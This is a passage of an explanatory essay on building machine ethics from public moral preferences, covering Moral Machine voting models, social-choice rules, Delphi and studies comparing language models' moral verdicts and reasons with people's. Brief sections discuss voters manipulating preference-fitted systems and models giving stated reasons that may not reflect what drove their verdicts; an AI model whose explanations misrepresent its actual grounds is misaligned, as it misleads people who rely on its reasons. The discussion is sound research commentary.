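Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew, with ten features and five options per dilemma. Voting with the fitted models picked the right winner in 84.3% of dilemmas when each voter gave 30 answers, and in 92.4% when each gave 100. When they doubled the number of features, accuracy with 30 answers fell to 74.6%. Each Moral Machine user's model had 23 weights to fit from only about 14 answers, so many of these models are probably poor. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few, and cite later work by Kim and colleagues that predicts users' choices better by using information from other voters in each voter's model.

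They could test the averaging step on the real data. They compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of an election among the individual models, estimating the winner by sampling. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

These are good results for averaging, but the election and the average both rely on the same fitted models, so a model that misrepresents its voter introduces error into both. The tests also do not show whether the voters are right, and if most users would sacrifice a homeless person to save an executive, a perfectly accurate system will do so too.

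### A voter who counts for more

Suppose three voters face options A and B, and in their models A's score minus B's score is −1, −1 and +3. Two of the three voters prefer B, but the average difference is +1/3, so the car chooses A.

A would have lost an election among the three models. By the formula above, the first two voters choose A 16% of the time and the third chooses it 99.9% of the time, so A gets an average of 44% of the vote. The case would therefore count as a failure in the averaging test, like the 1.8% of two-option dilemmas where the methods disagreed. Swap-dominance does not prevent this disagreement, because after averaging, the imaginary electorate favours A by 63% to 37%.

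Whether the third voter deserves this influence depends on what the +3 means. The model measures differences relative to the noise, so the size of a difference shows how predictably the voter chooses A. Someone who applies a simple rule without hesitation gets large weights, while someone who sees strong considerations on both sides and answers differently on different days gets small ones, even if the decision matters a great deal to them. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people whose answers are easy to predict. Some of them are consistent only because they have considered a single feature of the case, which weakens the argument that firm convictions should count for more.

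With so few answers, the size of the weights may not measure a voter's consistency. When a voter gives 14 answers and the model has 23 weights, some set of weights will often reproduce every answer. Doubling those weights makes the same answers more probable under the model, so no size is best. The size then depends on when the computation stops or on a limit that the programmer sets, and Noothigattu and colleagues do not mention such a limit.

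They make a related objection to a system for matching kidney donors, in which Freedman and colleagues turned survey answers into weights for eight types of patient. They point out that even if people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society. Their own system must similarly infer how much a person's view should count in the total from how reliably that person chooses an outcome.

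The best argument for averaging comes from welfare economics. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that a machine that follows the average weights maximises total benefit, provided that each person's score measures how much they benefit. That assumption is reasonable when the voters receive the goods themselves, but much less so when a Moral Machine user judges what should happen to strangers and gains nothing either way.

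### Minorities and strategic voters

One remedy is to rescale every voter's weights to the same overall size, so that nobody counts for more by being predictable. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse averaging under this restriction. They imagine a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group sharing the same preferences. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its preferences. If the dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the share on which the two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

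The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. Feffer and colleagues show that the minority wins a share of the disputed cases equal to

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority}}{\text{angle between the minority and the majority}}$$

This share is always smaller than the minority's share of the population, and it shrinks as the groups' preferences diverge. Some values that follow from the formula:

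| Share of all dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a minority of 20% | Disputes won by a minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 39% |
| One half | 16% | 37% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 26% |

A 20% minority therefore gets nearly its proportional share if it mostly agrees with its neighbours, but very little if it disagrees about almost everything. Ordinary majority voting would treat the minority worse in both cases, because a united majority would win every dispute. The objection to averaging is that it seems to offer a compromise but gives the least to the people who most need one.

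So far both groups have reported their preferences honestly. Feffer and colleagues then let each group report any arrow it likes to pull the average towards its true preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants. If the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. There is no equilibrium when the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed. For a minority of 40%, there is none once the groups disagree on about 77% of dilemmas.

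Moral Machine users had little reason to plan like this, because they were answering an online survey, not programming cars. They would have a reason if a government announced that the answers would bind manufacturers. The strategy also requires a good idea of what everyone else will report. Participants would have to carry it out by choosing between pictured crashes, whereas in the model they report their weights directly.

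Manipulation may not require coordination when the system does not fix the size of the weights. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit linear models like these to people's comparisons and then choose the behaviour with the highest total score. It constructs a case in which one participant ruins the result for everyone else by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody really cares about. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how often such manipulation would succeed.

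### Other ways to combine the votes

Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average of each weight with its median. A single participant then cannot gain by exaggerating, because making an extreme value more extreme does not change the median. But in their two-group model, the median for every weight is the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even if everyone answers honestly.

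A random dictatorship, in which the machine follows one voter drawn by lot, does better on both counts. Lying can only hurt the voter whose answers the machine uses, and a minority of 20% wins 20% of disputes on average. Feffer and colleagues report the traditional objections that this leaves too much to chance and that a major public decision should not rest on one person's opinion. If a car used this method, two identical crashes could end differently, which a court or a bereaved family may find hard to accept.

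Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship belongs to a larger family of rules that reward honesty. If a machine settles each dilemma by a vote that counts only which side people are on, such as a simple majority vote, nobody gains by overstating how strongly they feel. Such a rule also ignores genuine strong feelings, and they prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely and the majority slightly prefers the other side. In four sets of real choices, including one from the Moral Machine, they found that it lost only a limited fraction.

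Designers can also set a minimum for each person's outcome. One version maximises total benefit while ensuring that nobody does worse than if the machine had chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several minimums on 2,387 people's preferences about language model responses. The minimums protected the people whom the other methods harmed, but they lowered the average benefit. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

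For the three voters with scores of −1, −1 and +3, the rules give four different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the weights | A |
| One vote each | B |
| Follow a voter drawn at random | A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 |
| Maximise the total, with nobody worse off than under random choice | Toss a coin |

The coin toss follows because this is the only dilemma the three voters face. Over many dilemmas, the machine could make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. All four rules use the same survey answers, so those answers can't determine which rule a designer should adopt. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the weights and floors gains power over everyone else, and leave open who should set them.

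Averaging has one advantage over the usual way of training language models on human feedback, which pools everyone's comparisons and fits one model to them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues applied tests from voting theory to linear models of this kind and proved that a pooled model can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A. Averaging separate models of each voter cannot do this if the models are accurate, because each model scores A above B, so the average does too.

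Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, trace part of the difficulty to the features used to describe the options. If three options score 0, 1 and 2 on the only feature, a linear model can rank them upwards or downwards but cannot put the middle one first, even if every voter does. They designed a fitting method that penalises the model for contradicting a majority or a unanimous preference. On a real dataset, it produced about 16% fewer such contradictions than the standard method. Some contradictions are unavoidable, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A majority's verdict can also conflict with the reasons that majorities accept.

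### Voting as a fair procedure

Noothigattu and colleagues justify voting by arguing that there is no alternative. Philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, and self-driving cars need instructions now. People who cannot agree on what a car should do may still agree on a fair way to decide. This defence does not require the majority to be right. A person who loses a vote can accept the result because the procedure gave their view equal standing and favoured no option in advance.

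They also quote a more ambitious argument by Conitzer and colleagues, that combining many people's moral views may produce a better system than any individual's, since personal mistakes cancel out. Mistakes cancel only if people make them in different directions. Averaging would not remove the Moral Machine users' tendency to spare high-status characters, which many of them rejected when asked directly.

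The fairness argument supports some voting rules better than others. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that, at a minimum, a rule for repeated yes-or-no decisions should not leave every person on the losing side more than half the time. If it did, everyone would win more often under a rule that always decided the opposite. Only majority rules that give each voter a fixed weight are certain to pass this test whatever people's preferences turn out to be.

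Averaging can fail this test. Suppose the three voters face three crashes, and in each a different voter scores A above B by 3, while the other two score B above A by 1. Averaging selects A every time, so each voter loses two crashes out of three. With one vote each, B would win every time and each voter would lose only one. In this model, a score measures how predictable a voter's choice was, not how much they cared, so averaging can't be defended by saying that each voter got their way in the crash they cared about most. Averaging treats voters alike in that exchanging their names changes nothing, but it does not give them equal influence.

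A fair count also needs the right voters and a reasonable ballot. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later application of their method by Lee and colleagues, who worked with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had to live with the results. Many answered about 100 questions, and models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The procedural defence is fairly strong there but much weaker for the Moral Machine, where the voters selected themselves, did not know they were voting on a rule for cars and had no option to treat people equally.

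Voters in a democracy also accept limits on what a majority may decide. Noothigattu and colleagues allow for such limits by applying the law before the vote, and they hope designers will add ethical principles over time and use the vote only where those principles don't settle the choice. This works when a law forbids an act, because the car can remove that option from the ballot. The German commission's rule against distinguishing by age is harder to accommodate. If a car must hit either a child or an old woman, the rule permits either outcome but forbids choosing between them because of age. Both options therefore stay on the ballot, and the car chooses by age when it applies the voters' average weights. To comply with the rule, the designer would have to change those weights and overrule the voters.

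## Language models that match people's moral verdicts

The voting system built on the Moral Machine data can only judge crashes that its 23 numbers can describe. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer a passage, can give a moral verdict on any situation that someone types in ordinary words. Researchers can then count how often people agree with its verdicts.

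### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi on a public website. Visitors typed in a short phrase and received a short verdict. Delphi judged "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. It called driving a friend to the airport without bringing a licence irresponsible. A word like "irresponsible" partly indicates what is wrong with an act, but Delphi gave no other reasons or principles.

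Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the system in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and in a revised journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They further trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million moral judgments from crowd workers, mostly educated white Americans. Nearly 90% of the judgments came from one dataset of everyday social rules, for example that it is rude to talk loudly in a library.

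The developers used software to generate some of the 1.7 million items from human verdicts, so not every item is a separate human verdict. For example, they used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make a second item, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

Delphi's developers tested it on 1,000 examples that it had not seen in training and asked three crowd workers whether each answer was plausible. By majority vote, the workers judged 92.8% of the answers plausible. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without worked examples. The comparison favours Delphi because the test examples came from the same datasets as its training examples. Training on one in a thousand of those examples was enough for Delphi to score 86.9% on a similar automatic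 test.

Visitors soon found cases where Delphi failed. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

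The developers acknowledged that Delphi struggled with illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes one of their examples, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. A rule against all illegal acts would not solve this, because a medical emergency might excuse running one.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for statements about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have described actual conditions,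 since people in North Korea, for example, do lack many of these rights. A user who received only a "no" could not tell whether it meant that these people lack the right or that they should lack it.

### The average view as a norm

Talat, Blix and colleagues responded to the first Delphi paper with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and broadened their argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They spend little time on Delphi's offensive answers, because their objection would apply even to a model that gave none.

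Such a model learns to estimate how likely each judgment is, given a description of the situation. If the training works perfectly, the model can reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken when they supplied it. But Delphi's output looks like a verdict rather than a poll result. If 95% of crowd workers call one act wrong and 55% call another wrong, a model that returns the most likely verdict will return "it's wrong" for both, and the user won't learn that nearly half the workers disagreed about the second.

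Talat and colleagues argue that this output is a prescription, whatever its makers intended, because calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it. The most common view in the data then becomes the standard of correctness. They contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale. Moral judgments can't be checked in this way. In parts of Europe where most people hold hostile views about Roma, a model trained on local judgments could present that hostility as moral common sense.

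Someone who thinks that moral questions have right answers might still treat widespread agreement as evidence for an answer, but combining many people's judgments does not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can contest Delphi's verdicts. Moral views change through argument, and the abolition of slavery began with people who rejected what most of their contemporaries believed. To challenge a norm, people need to know what it is based on and who is accountable for it. The crowd workers can't answer for Delphi's verdicts, because they judged other situations and don't control how the model uses their judgments, and the developers present the output as a summary of other people's opinions. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy", because majority opinion is used to justify the verdicts but nobody gets to debate or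 vote on them.

The public loudly contested Delphi's verdicts, and the developers used the complaints. They selected 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked crowd workers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections reduced Delphi's error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. But the corrections were again verdicts from crowd workers, so a visitor with a good argument against one of Delphi's answers could affect the model only if the workers happened to agree with the argument's conclusion.

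### Reporting a view without endorsing it

The developers' main defence is that Delphi is descriptive. In their 2025 article, they write that they release the training data "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". They also argue that learning from many people's examples limits the role of the researchers' own values, whereas anyone who programs principles into a machine must first choose them.

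The first point is sound for the data, since a pollster who reports that most people would spare a child over an old man has not recommended anything. It is less convincing for the model, because Delphi returned "it's wrong" where a pollster would have written that 70% of respondents said so. If the website had shown percentages and described the respondents, the objection about norms would have been much weaker.

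The defence is weaker still when another program acts on the output. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a story-writing program towards the sentences it rated most moral, and other researchers have used it to keep software agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. In these systems, a prediction about what crowd workers would say determines what happens next. This seems harmless for short stories, but a car that used the same method would act on a forecast of public opinion.

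The 2025 article claims less for Delphi than the earlier paper did. The earlier paper said that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, while the 2025 article says that Delphi's predictions match crowd workers' labels at that rate. The developers now say that Delphi is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday decisions, and that any model trained only on crowd judgments will pick up the crowd's prejudices.

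Delphi's developers also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's verdicts against ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. It splits a phrase like "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, collects verdicts on each part from both Delphi and the rules, and looks for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid did somewhat better than Delphi on deliberately extreme queries and slightly worse on ordinary ones. Its answers are easier to contest because critics can see which rule or verdict led to them. But choosing Gert's rules gives up part of the neutrality that the developers had claimed for learning from examples.

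### The same verdict on different grounds

Delphi gave no reasons for its verdicts, so only the verdicts could be compared with people's. Newer language models will explain any verdict when asked. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares both the verdicts and the stated reasons that people and models gave on the same cases.

They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions, with 100 items in each of five domains:

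- The commonsense items ask whether an everyday action is morally wrong.
- The deontology items ask whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable.
- The justice items ask whether it is reasonable to expect a certain treatment.
- The utilitarianism items ask which of two outcomes is better.
- The virtue items ask whether a person shows a particular character trait.

Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and their majority verdict became the reference. The models received similar instructions to the annotators and the same answer options. Three were commercial frontier models from 2025, which newer models have since replaced, and four were smaller open models.

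The frontier models matched the human majority's verdict about as often as two annotators agreed with each other, which was on 88.1% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. The open models ranged from 78.5% to 85.9%. The frontier models matched the majority most often on everyday right and wrong, at 91% to 94%, and less often on justice and virtue, at 82% to 88%.

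Machidon and colleagues then compared the reasons. Anyone who judged an everyday action to be wrong had to tick one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and respectfulness. To measure how far two sets of ticks overlap, the researchers used the **Jaccard index**, which divides the number of principles that both parties ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked:

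$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital and does not turn up. An annotator ticks harm and promise-keeping, and a model ticks harm and respectfulness. They share one of the three principles ticked between them, so the overlap is 1/3, or 0.33. The overlap can range from 0, when they share no principles, to 1, when they tick exactly the same ones.

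For two of the domains, the researchers also recorded a single main reason for each verdict and counted how often two parties chose the same one. The averages were:

| Reasons compared | Between annotators | Between frontier models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in commonsense cases (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Principles in deontology cases (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
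| Main reason in deontology cases (same choice) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Main reason in justice cases (same choice) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The annotators' overlap with one another was only 0.42, so the 0.35 between people and models is not as low as it seems next to 88% agreement on verdicts. People who agree that an action is wrong often cite different principles, and many actions are wrong for more than one reason. Overlap between people and models is lower than overlap among people by 0.07 for commonsense principles and 0.03 for deontology principles. With only five annotators, a few personal habits could account for differences of that size. Someone who selects only harm will overlap by just 0.33 with a model that selects harm, justice and respectfulness, even though the model also selected harm. The figures for people and models include open models as well as frontier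 models.

The frontier models' reasons overlap with one another at 0.69, much more than the annotators' reasons do, even though the models come from three competing companies. A designer who consults all three models will get a narrower range of moral considerations than from three people.

The reasons each group gave most often are better evidence of a real difference. For excuses, the most common main reason among people was that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while among the frontier models it was "morally wrong" (57.0%). People cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it far less. On everyday wrongs, both groups cited harm most, but the frontier models cited respectfulness more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%).

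In one item, for example, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators did so mainly because the theft has nothing to do with the toll, while every model chose "morally wrong" as the main reason.

The driver might instead say, "No because I borrowed this car from my sister." Anyone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant can reject this one for the same reason, but anyone who rejected it because stealing is wrong needs a new reason. As with the three visitors who all clicked on "stay", people who agree on one case may disagree when a detail changes. Machidon and colleagues did not test such variations, so it remains a prediction that models whose stated reasons differ from people's will also reach different verdicts on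 new cases.

The toll booth result may also reflect a different interpretation of the options rather than a different view of the case. A theft is both irrelevant to the toll and morally wrong, but the form allowed only one main reason. Machidon and colleagues used only one set of prompts, and their annotators share a broadly Central European background, so different wording or different annotators could change the figures.

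The study also compares only stated reasons. A model may tick "respectfulness" because that word often appears in text about bad behaviour, even though something else determined its verdict. Machidon and colleagues accept this and make no claim about what happens inside the models. The annotators' ticks may not reveal what moved them either, since people also find reasons after reaching a verdict.

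Stated reasons matter to anyone who has to explain or dispute a decision, but a verdict score gives little information about them. For example, Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed considerably more from the annotators' mix than Claude's did.

### When the question changes

Matching people's views can also mean different things, because people may say that one act is right but expect most others to do something else. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests how language models handle this difference. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a close relative. Each prompt then asks one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would. The models had to answer yes or no and give a reason.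 The study used 1,296 prompts and six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The models nearly always favoured reporting the culprit when asked what is right. They were much less likely to answer that people would actually do so, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what is right. So the models had learned something in training about how loyalty affects people, but their answers about their own decisions did not reflect it. The researchers treat this as a possible source of insensitive advice. It could equally be a virtue, since many people who fail to report a relative's violent crime would agree that they should have.

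The stated reasons changed with the question. In one prompt, a person's best friend is burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, citing justice and the risk of harm. It then answered that people do not report such a friend, citing loyalty and the pain of betrayal. The researchers counted moral words in each answer and concluded that the model's priorities had shifted from fairness to loyalty.

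That conclusion overlooks the distinction between a reason that favours an act and a reason for which someone acts. In the second answer, loyalty explains why people stay silent but is not offered as a justification, so the two answers are consistent. A word count cannot detect this difference, because "loyalty" appears in both explanations and justifications.

Asking for reasons may also affect the verdicts. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave 27 moral dilemmas to 14 models and compared default versions with versions that reason at length before answering. Reasoning made the models more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but in some dilemmas it moved their verdicts further from most people's. The largest departures were in dilemmas about self-sacrifice or harm to family members. Requiring an explanation in the prompt also significantly changed the answers. A designer therefore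 cannot assume that a model tested without having to give reasons will reach the same verdicts when it has to justify them.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) finds that, in trolley dilemmas, more capable models tend to appeal to duties and rights when the two groups of people are the same size, and to consequences when one is larger. This may be sensible, because counting lives cannot settle a choice between equal groups. But the same pattern would appear if a model reached its verdict in some other way and then picked whichever theory supported it. Both studies date from before September 2025 and tested older models than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or ChatGPT 5.2.

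*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) suggests a way to tell these possibilities apart. It argues that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing the reasoning, which it calls "moral ventriloquism", though it presents this claim as an inference from correlations. The test would use pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action that logically follows. A model whose justification guides its choice should stay consistent across each pair, while one that only imitates good justifications should often recommend an action its own argument does not support.

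Until someone runs such tests, people have to check the reasons themselves, and they may do it badly. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read models' moral reasoning, some of which contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error, and they missed omitted considerations more often than contradictions or invented facts. This is a particular problem for models that match people's verdicts nearly nine times out of ten, because readers will usually agree with the verdict and so have little cause to doubt the reasons.

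## The objection that preferences are not reasons, and the replies

Suppose researchers fixed every problem described so far, so that their sample is representative, respondents give the same answers a week later, and the machine follows a fair combination of their views. Designers would then know what the public prefers, but critics argue that designers would still lack a reason to make a car act on those preferences. This objection combines four arguments with different premises, and a reply that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

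### Acceptance, legitimacy and correctness

Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences need not be the primary arbiter of policy, so they claim less for the Moral Machine than many of their critics assume. They argue for consulting the public on the grounds that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens rejected them, and that policymakers who depart from a strong public preference, such as the one for sparing children, need to explain why. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports that Bonnefon, who worked on the survey, has explained that its purpose was not to decide by polling what ought to be done.

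These claims are easier to assess if we separate three questions about a crash rule. **Acceptance** is whether people will buy and ride in cars that follow the rule, and tolerate them on the road. **Legitimacy** is whether whoever made the rule had the right to impose it and gave the people who live under it a proper say. **Correctness** is whether the car should do what the rule requires. A parliament can legitimately pass a mistaken rule, and a manufacturer might secretly program the correct rule without any right to impose it on pedestrians. Buyers may gladly accept a car that protects them at everyone else's expense, but their acceptance doesn't make its rule legitimate or correct.

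The claim that rejected solutions are useless is about what people will accept. Survey answers are relevant evidence of that, though purchases and protests would be better. Acceptance also matters morally, because more people die if a rule they reject keeps them in more dangerous cars.

The demand for an explanation has more to do with legitimacy. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out that a law without public support can still be legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in the process that produced it, for instance by electing the legislators. But they think that when a government is still choosing between policies, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, although other considerations can outweigh it.

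### From what people choose to what a car should do

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to AI systems that learn values from human behaviour. For dilemma surveys, the argument is:

1. The results of a survey are facts about what people chose.
2. Facts alone never entail what anyone should do.
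3. Therefore, the results of a survey alone do not entail what a car should do.

The objection is hard to fault, but it rules out very little. Crash-test data alone do not entail that anyone should wear a seat belt, but they support wearing one when combined with the premise that people should avoid needless injury. Survey results could likewise become evidence for a moral conclusion if someone supplied and defended a suitable premise.

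The argument applies to legitimacy as well as correctness, since "most people want this rule, so the government may impose it" also infers a norm from a fact. It does not apply to a forecast that people will accept a rule, because that is a factual claim.

Several premises could connect survey results to a conclusion about cars, and each needs support that the survey itself does not provide:

| Normative premise | What it would need |
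|---|---|
| Designers should prefer a rule that people will accept, because more people then switch to safer cars | Evidence that survey answers predict what people buy and tolerate, and that the lives saved outweigh whatever is wrong with the rule |
| In a democracy, a policy's match with public preferences is some reason to adopt it | Answers about the policy itself from a representative sample of the people who will live under it, and limits on what a majority may decide |
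| A moral intuition that people share across cultures is evidence of what is right | Signs that respondents understood the case and reflected on it, and that no common bias explains their agreement |
| What is right for a group depends on that group's own beliefs | An argument for moral relativism, a choice of group, and a decision about which of its beliefs count |
| A machine should maximise a score that represents people's values | An argument that one score can represent values that conflict with each other |

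A survey would come closest to settling the matter if relativism were true. Paulo and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Pölzler, who argues that relativism is more defensible than people commonly think. A relativist designer would still have to decide whether the relevant group is a country, one of the three clusters or everyone on the road. If any belief counts, anyone who disagrees with the majority is wrong about what is right for that group. A relativist can avoid this by counting only beliefs that survive reflection, but then quick clicks on a website are not enough.

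The voting system also relies on the score premise, since it gives every voter 23 weights. Spizzirri objects that such systems only move Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because assuming that human values take this form is itself a normative commitment. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

Every argument for a practical conclusion has a normative premise somewhere, so moving the gap is not a fault in itself. Spizzirri's stronger point is that designers treat this premise as a modelling choice, so nobody feels obliged to defend it.

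Spizzirri also argues that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to manipulate the system, and that no amount of further behavioural data can show which. The second claim is too strong, because researchers can detect a whim by asking again on another day, as Boerstler and colleagues did, and a misunderstanding by checking comprehension. But such data cannot show whether people ought to have the commitments they have.

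An article in The Conversation, written the day the Moral Machine results appeared, raises a different difficulty with the democratic premise. It argues that democratic decisions involve participation, debate and mutual justification as well as counting votes. In its example, a human driver tries to justify her actions in an accident by pointing out that they match other people's views. Few would think she had justified them. A legislature that has debated a rule is in a better position to justify it, because its members had to answer objections before they voted.

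### Prejudice that many people share

Even someone who accepts intuitions as evidence may distrust many of the preferences that a survey collects:

1. A survey records prejudiced preferences along with all the others.
2. Prejudice does not justify a policy, however many people share it.
3. Therefore, the popularity of a preference does not by itself justify building it into a car.

The Moral Machine did not ask users to choose between ethnic groups, religions or nationalities. Savulescu and colleagues expect that the public would have shown preferences among these groups too. In smaller studies with similar dilemmas, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and in some cases people discriminated by race, social class or disability. Nearly everyone would ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group, however strong.

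The Conversation says the researchers were right to leave out race and nationality. In doing so, they made a moral judgment about which preferences could count before they had any data. They made the opposite judgment about social status, which they included.

The form of the questions may also have encouraged prejudice. Jaques objects in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that asking users to choose between a large woman and a fit man, with no other information, invites them to express their biases. A respondent who must choose will look for a difference between the two, and body size is one of the few shown.

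Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, draws a much broader conclusion. He thinks our intuitive judgments about particular cases probably derive from discarded religions, distorted views of sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. He suggests that it would be best to forget all these judgments, which would leave designers with moral theory as their guide.

Savulescu and colleagues give three replies to this broader view. The first is that the theories conflict. In the trolley problem, utilitarians hold that one must divert the trolley from the five people towards the one, while some philosophers who emphasise duties think this is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance. Policymakers who are free to choose among these theories can choose whichever suits their existing opinions.

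Many theories, and arguably all, also rest on intuitions about cases. Those intuitions come from a small number of philosophers whose backgrounds may be unusual, so rejecting public intuitions risks replacing the tyranny of the majority with a "tyranny of the unusual few".

The remaining reply is that philosophers' intuitions are no more robust than the public's in the ways psychologists have tested. Philosophers are also subject to framing effects, in which the wording or order of the cases changes the answer. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of expertise reduces these effects.

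Together the replies make a good case against relying on experts' intuitions while excluding the public. They are less effective against Singer, who can treat the framing evidence as a reason to trust neither group. To answer him, Savulescu and colleagues need the claim that his own theory also depends on intuitions, a claim they consider arguable but not certain.

Even if philosophers and Moral Machine users are equally susceptible to framing, it does not follow that they are equally reliable as sources of policy. A philosopher who relies on a biased intuition usually publishes it as part of an argument, where critics can find the bias and attack it. A Moral Machine user chooses an outcome without giving reasons that critics could examine. Publication corrects a bias, however, only if some readers do not share it.

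These arguments do not show that any particular preference is free of prejudice, and Savulescu and colleagues do not claim that they do. They treat a shared intuition as a **defeasible reason**, which supports a conclusion unless a stronger consideration outweighs it or something undermines it, such as evidence that the intuition stems from bias. They therefore propose a procedure that screens public preferences for bias and tests them against ethical theories.

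The preference for sparing the young shows why such testing is necessary. It might come from contempt for old people, or from the thought that a child loses more years of life. The survey cannot show which it is, and only the second is a reason a policymaker could defend in public.

This argument is about correctness. A prejudiced rule may be popular with buyers, which makes acceptance a dangerous standard on its own.

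### A rule for every car

Suppose that a respondent is unprejudiced and has thought carefully about a particular crash. Jaques argues that the answer still does not tell a designer what to program, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Her argument can be set out like this:

1. Programming a car means adopting a rule for every car that runs the program.
2. A choice that is acceptable in one crash may be unacceptable as a rule, because its effects accumulate and people adapt to it.
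3. The Moral Machine asked about one crash at a time.
4. Therefore, its answers do not tell us which rule to adopt.

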